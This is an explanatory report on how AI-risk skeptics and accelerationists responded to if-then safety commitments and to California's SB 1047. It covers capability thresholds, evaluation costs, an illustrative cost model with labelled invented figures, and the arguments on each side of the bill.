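# How AI risk skeptics and accelerationists have responded to if-then safety commitments

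## What are if-then commitments, and who are their skeptics?

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a specified dangerous capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must pause if they are not ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first set in September 2023. Most other leading AI companies have since published their own, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these commitments to write rules.

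The conditional form has a political purpose as well as a technical one. People disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but to accept a conditional promise they need to agree only on what should happen if a certain ability appears. Its designers therefore hoped that doubters would accept it too. Some did, but others campaigned against laws built on the same idea. Although the word "skeptic" groups these opponents together, their reasons differed.

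### One commitment, part by part

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the fullest worked example of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky had helped develop the idea a year earlier with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His example is about a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would let far more people try.

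The "if" part is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the commitment starts to apply. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire. In this example, a model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than one in ten. Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise in the field. This detail is needed because a looser phrase such as "helps with weapons" would also cover a chemistry textbook.

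Someone then has to find out whether a given model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices the model and the real task and compare them with a control group. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in, or have a human expert play the part of a future model, to learn which steps are hardest. Most often they ask the model written questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is far easier than coaching a novice through the whole task, so a model that fails is very unlikely to be a competent adviser, but passing doesn't show that it is one. For models that pass, Karnofsky proposed a "limit eval" in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes even that, the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that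 it has the capability.

Tests underestimate a model when the tester prompts it poorly or gives it too few tools, and overestimate it when it has memorized similar problems. To guard against underestimates, a developer can add a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold. The trigger is the judgment that a model has reached a threshold, and a buffer makes the trigger occur earlier. A buffer therefore causes some false triggers, in which the model does not pose the danger. People who think the danger is remote have reason to ask how many false triggers there will be.

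In Karnofsky's example, the "then" part has two conditions. First, the developer may offer the model only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, which outside testers might check by trying to extract it. Second, the developer must store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests, so stealing them would defeat the first safeguard. Publishing them would too, so an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, cannot meet the storage condition. Karnofsky left open whether the benefits of open release could sometimes justify an exception.

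A developer that cannot meet the conditions should not deploy or even store the model. In practice, this probably means halting further development once warning signs appear. Karnofsky accepted that a voluntary commitment might include an escape clause releasing a company from its promise if a rival that had made no such commitment came close to building a more capable model.

Karnofsky reserved capability thresholds for dangers with very high stakes and costly or slow safeguards. By very high stakes he meant a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it now. AI-assisted fraud falls outside these criteria because banks could strengthen their defenses after the first incidents, before the losses grew too large.

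### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic put it into practice that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, according to its *Frontier safety* page. Documents that set out a company's if-then commitments are known collectively as safety frameworks.

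Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made an international pledge of the same form, published by the UK government as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. The signatories included Anthropic and OpenAI, but also Meta and Mistral AI, whose leaders had little patience with talk of catastrophe. Each company would set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

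METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twenty signatories to the pledge by December 2025 and twelve published frameworks. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, had all three parts of the full if-then form.

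The three oldest frameworks have also moved away from the original pattern. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) stays closest to it. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a lower tier for significant risks and a higher one for severe risks. At the higher tier, the company must support its decision with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may wait until a model reaches that tier to choose the specific safeguards.

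Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the company's earlier promise to pause on its own, and now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. To guard against novices seeking a weapon, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections, including filters against dangerous requests and controls on who may bypass them. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

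OpenAI has since moved toward written arguments too. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The proposal has no capability threshold.

The "then" part once consisted of measures named in advance, but increasingly it is a case that the developer must make. This gives companies room to adapt. It also makes it harder to estimate beforehand how burdensome a triggered commitment would be, which a skeptic would want to know when deciding whether to accept the bargain.

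### Promises and laws, capability and compute

Every commitment in a safety framework starts out voluntary. The company writes it, interprets it and can rewrite it. The wording may also leave the company considerable discretion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's text secures no particular safeguard. A mandatory commitment is one that a regulator or court can enforce. Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments as prototypes, useful for learning which tests and safeguards work, and expected that regulation would eventually have to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also lists principles for legislation separately from steps the company has taken by choice.

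Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that frameworks have served as a foundation for law. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sits between the two kinds, because the state enforces commitments whose content the company chose. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, explain in it how they set and assess capability thresholds, and comply with what they wrote. It does not specify where the thresholds should be.

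That law also depends on a compute threshold, defined by the amount of computation used to train a model. Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Lawmakers use computation as a proxy for capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while capability can be measured only by testing the model. The proxy is crude because training methods improve, so a later model can reach the same ability with less computation and fall below the threshold, and because a large model may have no dangerous skills. In California, the compute threshold determines which developers the law covers, and the capability thresholds in each company's framework determine what those developers must do. Objections to one kind of threshold often don't apply to the other, and critics of particular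 bills have not always said which they meant.

### Four kinds of doubt

In this report, a risk skeptic is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, far off, or supported by too little evidence to guide policy. An accelerationist wants AI developed faster and sees restriction as the greater danger, whatever they think of the risk. The two groups overlap, so asking what exactly a person doubts is more useful than asking which group they belong to.

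Some doubt that the dangerous capabilities will come soon. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that large language models lack basic ingredients of intelligence, such as a working model of the physical world, and will not lead to human-level AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI methods may improve suddenly but expect the effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that firms and institutions change slowly and that safety concerns already hold back adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm. This is a good argument about the economy, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since a terrorist could use a dangerous capability before firms and institutions adapt to AI.

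On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different doubt, about marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. They grant that the risk of bioweapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they argue that information about such weapons is already online, so this is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that the best defenses, such as controlling dangerous materials, work the same way with or without AI.

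Companies have adopted part of this reasoning, but with different baselines. For its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind also considers what other publicly available models can do when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The choice of baseline can decide how risky a model appears. As a model improves, it looks more dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, but it adds almost no risk compared with an equally capable rival that has few safeguards, however dangerous both models are.

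Others distrust the government that would apply the remedy. They include libertarian analysts such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and venture investors such as Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz fought California's first AI safety bill in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor report that some of that bill's opponents were self-interested companies. In their experience, many of the scholars and progress advocates who also opposed it mainly objected that the state was exceeding its legitimate authority based on premises these opponents did not share. Someone with this worry can support a company's promise and oppose a law with the same wording.

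Effective accelerationists (often called "e/acc") doubt that slowing down is ever worth it, so they have no use for a pause, however well its threshold is chosen. They usually argue that technology has improved nearly every measure of human welfare, and that the burden of proof therefore lies on whoever wants less of it. A fringe goes further and welcomes more capable minds even at humanity's expense.

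Holding one of these doubts doesn't determine a person's view of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing and bans on open-weight models, but they favor transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. People who want AI to develop quickly can also take its dangers seriously. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) aimed to win the AI race and cut regulation, but it also warned that AI could create new ways to make dangerous pathogens and called for federal evaluation of the most advanced models for national security risks.

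People on nearly every side of the debate have a financial interest in it. Karnofsky disclosed in his 2024 paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI; he later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Dario Amodei proposes legislation for an industry in which he runs one of the largest firms. Andreessen Horowitz holds stakes in AI companies, including Mistral, which releases open-weight models. LeCun worked for Meta while it was giving away the weights of its Llama models, then left to found a start-up on a rival approach. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, runs a company that designs AI hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor hold academic posts and have a smaller interest, a popular book on the overselling of AI.

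## Why were skeptics expected to accept them?

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the earliest public case for if-then commitments, already predicted that they could appeal to skeptics. It came out in the same month as Anthropic's policy and used the same name for a safety framework, "responsible scaling policy" or RSP. METR wanted RSPs to appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and sought a moratorium, and to people who thought it too early to worry and believed that developers had to build more advanced systems before anyone could understand the threat. Under an RSP, development would stop if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue if the worries were overblown. Both groups have a reason to agree because each expects the tests to prove it right. METR added the condition that the evaluations must be sufficiently accurate.

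A month later, *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) described three groups of doubters. Some people found the risks far off or ridiculous. Some thought the risks were real and near but expected work on security and safety to keep up. Others thought the risks were real but fairly small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky wrote that all of these people "should support RSPs", though he was far from sharing their views. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path, and he would have paused AI development at once if it had been up to him. He turned to conditional pauses partly because he saw little hope of a large coalition for an immediate one.

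The groups can't all have the same reason to agree, though Karnofsky didn't give each its own. Someone who finds the danger far-fetched expects the trigger never to fire, while someone who trusts safety research expects it to fire and the safeguards to be ready. For someone worried about American leadership, a trigger that fires could be very damaging, because a pause might hand the lead to a rival. The argument works best for the person who finds the danger far-fetched, whom Karnofsky had in mind in 2024 when he called the commitment an "appealing compromise". People who think the capability will take a very long time to emerge, if it ever does, might expect the commitment to require "little beyond running evaluations".

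Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, applied the same reasoning to two groups in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that supporters of open-weight release, and people who doubted that language models would ever become general human-level AI, need not oppose conditional rules, because a threshold that no model reaches restricts nobody. He also argued that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already enjoy, and that the strictest conditions would apply only to later models. This argument might persuade anyone to sign early, whatever they believe about the danger, but it also suggests that some would sign without thinking hard about what they had promised.

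Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, said the least about skeptics. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that RSPs were desirable under a wider range of beliefs than a global pause, and that the basic idea should appeal to people with varied views of the risk. The only such person he then described was a pessimist, who might put the probability of a global catastrophe above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy. It would be a stretch to say he predicted that skeptics would sign up.

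In 2024, critics of California's Senate Bill 1047, many of whom doubted that AI would cause catastrophes, were asking for "evidence-based" policy. The newsletter Transformer replied that a conditional rule is evidence-based because its restrictions begin only when there is evidence for them. Until then, a company only has to make a plan and test its models regularly. Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic" and noted that a group of prominent scholars had themselves proposed matching policy responses to conditions. It challenged anyone who wanted evidence-based regulation to name the evidence that would change their mind, and suggested that those who refused might want no regulation.

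### What would a doubter expect to pay?

These arguments share an estimate of cost that none of the writers set out as a sum. Doing so makes it easier to see where a skeptic could disagree. For a developer, or for someone who cares about the costs that developers bear, the expected cost of accepting a conditional rule is roughly

E + pM + fM + rL

where

- E is the cost of evaluations and paperwork, which the developer pays whatever happens;
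- M is the cost of the safeguards or the pause if the trigger fires;
- p is the chance of a true trigger, in which the model really does pose the danger;
- f is the chance of a false trigger;
- r is the chance that lawmakers or regulators later tighten the rule;
- L is the cost of the tighter rule.

The designers' argument covers E and pM. If p is close to zero, so is pM, which leaves little more than E, the cost of evaluations. This is what Karnofsky means by "little beyond running evaluations."

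In an example with invented numbers, evaluations cost $5 million, a triggered pause costs $500 million, and a tighter rule would cost $1 billion. The skeptic puts the chance of a true trigger at 1%, a false trigger at 5%, and later tightening at 20%.

| Case (figures in $ million, all invented) | E | pM | fM | rL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' argument | 5 | 5 | not counted | not counted | 10 |
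| All four costs | 5 | 5 | 25 | 200 | 235 |
| All four costs, but p = 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 200 | 230 |
| All four costs, but r = 1% | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 45 |

By the designers' count, the commitment costs $10 million, which a large developer would hardly notice. By the full count, it costs $235 million. Certainty that the danger is imaginary, which was supposed to make the offer cheap, reduces that total by only $5 million. The total depends much more on how far the skeptic trusts the tests and the people who will write the next version of the rule. If r falls from 20% to 1%, the total drops to $45 million, and false triggers become the largest item.

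A false trigger costs the same $500 million as a true one but protects nobody. When a true trigger fires, the skeptic was wrong about the danger and would then want the protection the money pays for. So a person who thinks p is near zero can refuse the bargain without being confused or secretly opposing all regulation. Transformer did not account for this possibility when it voiced suspicion of people who would not name a trigger. Its challenge still has some force, because a skeptic who fears only that the rule will be tightened could name a trigger and ask for limits on how the rule may change.

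### How likely was a tighter rule?

Whether such rules do tighten is an empirical question, but skeptics in 2023 could also read that the designers wanted stricter ones. METR described RSPs as a first step toward stricter rules based on evaluations, and expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves. In late October 2023, it revised its page because some readers worried that it seemed to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. METR wrote in the revised version that they are not a substitute, "now or in the future".

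Karnofsky wrote that people could agree that certain conditions would justify a pause without agreeing that no others would. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that the world needed to prepare for a pause, and that people could revise the conditions from there. He also thought regulation should "almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves". Christiano expected RSPs to build momentum for regulation and to lend legitimacy to the idea of serious precautions. He would have had significant reservations about them if he had believed they made regulation harder.

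These passages were replies to critics on the other side, who wanted an immediate pause and feared that governments would settle for companies' promises. Skeptics could read them too, which was bad for the compromise, because calling the conditions a starting point alarms people who think them unnecessary, even if it reassures those who think them too weak. Anyone who had read these posts would have found it hard to set r at 1%.

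A defender of the bargain has two answers. The first is that the rule would tighten only if the evidence called for it, so the extra burden would bring real protection, as it would when a trigger is set off by a real danger. This answer works for a skeptic who trusts whoever will judge the evidence, but it does little for a libertarian who expects officials to find reasons to extend their powers.

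The other answer seems stronger to me. It is that r should measure only how much a skeptic's acceptance of the mild rule raises the chance of tightening. If there is a 15% chance that lawmakers will impose the strict rule whatever the skeptic does, then accepting the mild one adds five percentage points. In the invented example, tightening then accounts for $50 million, and the total is $85 million. Acceptance might even lower the chance, if lawmakers decide that the mild rule is enough. Karnofsky counted it as a risk that governments might not regulate, or might simply write companies' policies into law, but for a skeptic that possibility would be a good reason to sign.

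The answer also depends on who controls the rule. A company can loosen a framework it wrote itself, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it cannot loosen a statute. Early advocacy sometimes failed to distinguish company policies from laws. One reader who later returned to Hubinger's post complained that it used "RSP" to mean both a regulation and a voluntary commitment. In Hubinger's plan, companies would adopt policies first, and governments would then base binding rules on them. Under that plan, a skeptic who welcomed a company's promise because it restricted nobody was also welcoming the first step toward a law.

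### False triggers and the price of a pause

The designers recognized the risk of false triggers. METR warned that the science of evaluation was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without "constantly sounding false alarms". But it listed this among the downsides of RSPs and left it out of its argument for their broad appeal, where it would have weakened the claim that skeptics had little to lose.

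The two sides of the compromise have conflicting interests in how early a threshold is set. Christiano praised Anthropic's first threshold because he thought it was early enough to have a well over 90% chance of triggering before an irreversible catastrophe. An earlier threshold gives the worried side the safety it wants, but, like a buffer, it also causes more false triggers, which burden the doubtful side.

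Better tests could help both sides, but they cost money, so lowering the false-trigger rate f means raising the evaluation budget E. In the example, doubling the budget to $10 million would cost an extra $5 million and save $15 million if it cut false triggers from 5% to 2%. It is less clear whether developers can buy this kind of accuracy. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

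In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high. Nobody had shown the models to be harmless either, so this was not plainly a false trigger. A worried person could count it under p and a doubter under f, and the company bore the burden of the safeguards either way. The original argument had assumed that the tests would eventually show one side to be right. If they stay ambiguous, both sides can keep their beliefs while the doubter continues to bear the burden of the safeguards.

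The cost to a skeptic depends on the safeguard. Anthropic said it had put these protections in place at reasonable cost. For the next levels of capability, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the expected standard in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. A single value of M can't represent this range. In the example, false triggers would cost $2.5 million if M were $50 million, which few people would fight over, but $250 million if M were $5 billion, which is more than the cost of the tightening, the largest item in the original sum. An escape clause reduces M for a voluntary commitment, but a law has such a clause only if its drafters include one.

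### The problems Karnofsky listed

Several limitations that Karnofsky listed in his 2024 paper support a skeptic's case. He warned that many of the evaluations and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived in a year or two, so some money might go to evaluations that taught developers nothing about real danger. Evaluators would probably never be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in a model completely, so he concluded that people who feared imminent catastrophe might find the framework too lax. But the same uncertainty can also lead a developer who chooses to be careful to trigger a commitment when the model isn't dangerous.

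He also conceded that it is hard to tell whether a specific risk outweighs the accompanying benefits, and that some people think it is useless to try to weigh the two in advance. Today's commitments might prepare for the wrong dangers. Enforcement might fail widely, leaving responsible developers at a disadvantage while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. The framework might also suit some risks badly, especially those that build up through many small incidents.

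He thought it was probably too early for policymakers to require companies to follow particular if-then commitments, and suggested that practices might be mature enough for formal standards in about two years at the soonest. A skeptic arguing in 2024 that the tests weren't ready for a binding law could have quoted him.

Nothing on the list addresses a rule that becomes stricter without good reason. Where Karnofsky discussed strictness, he worried that rules would not be strict enough. For someone whose main fear is rL, this is the paper's most important gap.

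A skeptic could also point to Karnofsky's family and financial ties to Anthropic, which he disclosed in 2023 and 2024, and to his full-time job there from January 2025. These ties do not make his reasoning wrong, but they meant that a leading advocate of the compromise was close to a company that had already adopted it and could presumably afford the required evaluations.

By 2026 Karnofsky was giving more weight to the burdens that his earlier argument had left out. He wrote that safety advocates should seek the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He warned that if RSPs imposed huge burdens for modest safety benefits, they could provoke a backlash, "making a broad set of people dislike RSPs and safety generally".

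## How did skeptics respond when conditional rules became bills?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have written into law much of what the large AI companies had promised voluntarily. Many people who thought catastrophe remote fought the bill hard. It was the first real test of the prediction, made by the designers of if-then commitments, that such people would have little reason to object. In July LeCun posted that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" (Fortune, 2024). It passed the Senate 32–1 and the Assembly 48–16, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

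### What Senate Bill 1047 required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) pointed out that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

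The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably serious harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of the marginal-risk test that many skeptics ask for.

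Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. Before releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. From 2026, it would also have needed an independent audit every year.

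One clause had the full if-then form. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its developer could not release it. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The state could also seek damages.

SB 1047 was an imperfect test of opinion on pure if-then rules. A pure if-then rule would require little beyond testing from the developer of a harmless model. SB 1047 required security measures, shutdown controls, audits and signed statements for any model with a large enough training run, even if the model later proved harmless. Someone could therefore oppose the bill and still accept the idea of conditional rules. Some people also supported the bill for parts unrelated to thresholds, such as its protection for whistleblowers.

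### The exemption that critics attacked

Early drafts came closer to the original bargain. According to LawAI, a legal research group, a developer could have taken on fewer duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption." To do so, it would have had to certify that it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or might plausibly develop, certain hazardous capabilities.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) also attacked this provision, listing it first among its concerns. The letter said the provision would force developers to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. That overstated the standard, which required reasonable exclusion rather than a guarantee. But the letter identified a real difficulty. Karnofsky had conceded that ruling out dangerous capabilities is hard even for a finished model, and this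 draft asked developers to come close to doing so for models that did not yet exist.

The final bill contains no such exemption. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024) that opponents had killed a provision that only narrowed the bill, presumably without realizing it. He may be wrong about what they realized, but without the exemption the full set of duties applied to every covered model, which made the bill worse for people who thought the danger imaginary.

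### Which clauses did opponents name?

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, came closest to rejecting capability thresholds in principle. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*, Ng (2024) objected to designating any model as having a "hazardous capability". He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that nobody knows how to build a motor that cannot do harm, so regulators should write rules for the blender and the bomb. If Ng is right, no threshold could fix the bill. The comparison fits a medical product built on a model better than it fits a model that gives weapons advice directly, where there is no separate product between the model and the person misusing it.

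Ng's later objections were about legal exposure. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he asked how a team could certify under penalty of perjury what harms its model might cause when leading researchers did not know. He worried that a prosecutor might years later persuade a jury that precautions taken in good faith had not been "reasonable". He also distrusted the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state body whose five-person board could change the fine-tuning threshold and, he thought, would be an easy target for lobbyists.

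Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also worried about liability. Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that developers could not predict every use of their models and would "act defensively" if the law held them responsible for misuse. She thought the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete. She called the thresholds arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She wrote that she was not against governing AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better law. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, noted that Andreessen Horowitz had recently invested in her start-up, an investment her article did not mention.

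The most detailed attack was a letter from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which objected to the thresholds, the perjury clause, the civil penalties, the shutdown requirement and the treatment of open-source models. It also argued that the bill was unconstitutional and that the law already prohibited the crimes the bill was meant to prevent. Some of these objections were right. The draft required shutdown controls for every covered model and added the words "controlled by a developer" only for derivatives, so the firm could reasonably read the requirement to include models already released to the public. Wiener insisted that he had never intended this. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly criticized the bill's opponents, agreed that the wording could have caused confusion.

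The letter was less careful about the thresholds. To show how quickly the law's coverage would grow, it stated that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, among them Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1. But it was counting all the computation used to train each model from scratch, while the clause counted only the computation a developer used to fine-tune a model that the law already covered.

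The fiercest exchange was over whether developers could go to prison. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a letter warning that developers could be jailed "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not count. Andreessen Horowitz answered that officers would still have to swear to vague estimates of risk, and that lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger, making the statements less informative. That seems a fair point about the quality of the statements, but it does not support the claim about jail.

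Meta and several members of Congress said that no one could yet take the measurements the bill required. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that no benchmarks existed for the required safety tests. House Science Committee Democrats called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped". In terms of the earlier cost estimate, these critics expected a high rate of false triggers, a weakness the designers had admitted.

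OpenAI, whose leaders did not doubt AI's power, objected that the dangers were a national security matter for the federal government to handle. Mowshowitz found no other specific complaint in its four-page letter and asked whether OpenAI would support the same text as a federal bill. He also noticed that the company was backing another California bill at the time, on labeling AI-generated content. A company can consistently want the federal government to handle bioweapons and a state to handle deepfakes, but that position is narrower than opposing state regulation in general.

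### Did the August amendments change minds?

In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments, many of which Anthropic had requested. The amendments addressed most of the clauses critics had objected to.

| Clause | Draft before the amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | State could sue over negligent practices before any harm | Main penalty only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements | Perjury | Ordinary civil liability |
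| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", a long-established legal standard |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board within an existing agency |
| Fine-tuned models | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Shutdown controls | All covered models, on one reading | Only models the developer controls |

Brookings judged the change to enforcement the most significant and thought it greatly weakened the bill's protection. A cautious developer might still have worried, because the final text listed court injunctions separately and did not make them conditional on harm. The new agency rules were more reassuring, because officials could not have used them to extend the law to cheaper models. From 2027 officials could have changed the number of operations in the threshold, but the statute fixed the $100 million figure except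 for inflation adjustments.

The amendments won over Anthropic, which already believed in the danger, but not the skeptics. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an opponent's commentary, conceded that the bill's treatment of criminal liability had improved but argued that it still punished researchers instead of wrongdoers. It quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, who said there was little evidence for the bill and that liability for downstream use would still hurt open-source developers.

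Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which promote open-source AI, wrote in early August that they shared the bill's goals but wanted changes. When the bill went to the governor, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still warned of serious harm to open source. In September LeCun responded to a letter supporting the bill from more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, he attributed their "distorted view" of near-term AI to inexperience and to overestimates of how fast their employers could progress. His doubt about capabilities made him angrier about the bill, though it should have made the bill seem less burdensome to him.

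### "Nothing to fear"

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that some of the opposition to it seemed inconsistent. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just spent two years at OpenAI, made this argument in the comments under his *In Support of SB 1047*. He wrote that anyone who finds it ridiculous that current AI could cause serious harm should have no objection to a liability rule, because the rule has real consequences only if such harm occurs. Wiener's argument to companies was that the large labs had already publicly promised to do the testing the bill called for. Lovely argued that accelerationists find it hard to claim both that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution and that it cannot enable a catastrophe.

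One of several readers who answered Aaronson, signing as Neil, pointed out that companies would have to file safety plans whether or not anything went wrong. Neil argued that this would be pure waste if the technology turned out to be safe. Otherwise, courts would judge each company's conduct against those plans, so companies would copy one another for legal protection and might all fail in the same way.

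Nick Moran was willing to accept reasonable testing, but he objected that a developer also had to plan for modified versions of its model, including combinations with software that did not exist yet. He could not see how anyone could do this without keeping the weights private. Aaronson replied that the purpose of the law was to stop a company from publishing weights it knew would let strangers start a pandemic. This reply addresses models known to be dangerous, but not Moran's complaint about models that nobody could show to be safe.

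A third reader, Seth Finkelstein, suspected that large firms would use the law to drain the funds of smaller rivals, who would have to pay lawyers and experts to prove that the law did not apply to them.

The retort works against someone who fears only damages after a disaster, and the August amendments strengthened it by removing much of the enforcement that could come earlier. It does not address the fixed costs or the fear that the rules would later be tightened. Aaronson thought only this fear made sense of the tech leaders' hostility, because they might see the bill as a "stalking horse" for people who wanted to stop the industry. He dismissed the objection because it would count against any AI regulation, but a libertarian would be unlikely to see that as a flaw. Even a supporter writing in The Nation (2024) granted that someone certain the risks could never materialize had no reason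 to want the bill.

### A veto on other grounds

Newsom rejected the bill for reasons few of its opponents had given. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on how much money and computation went into a model or on the system's actual risks. He warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting.

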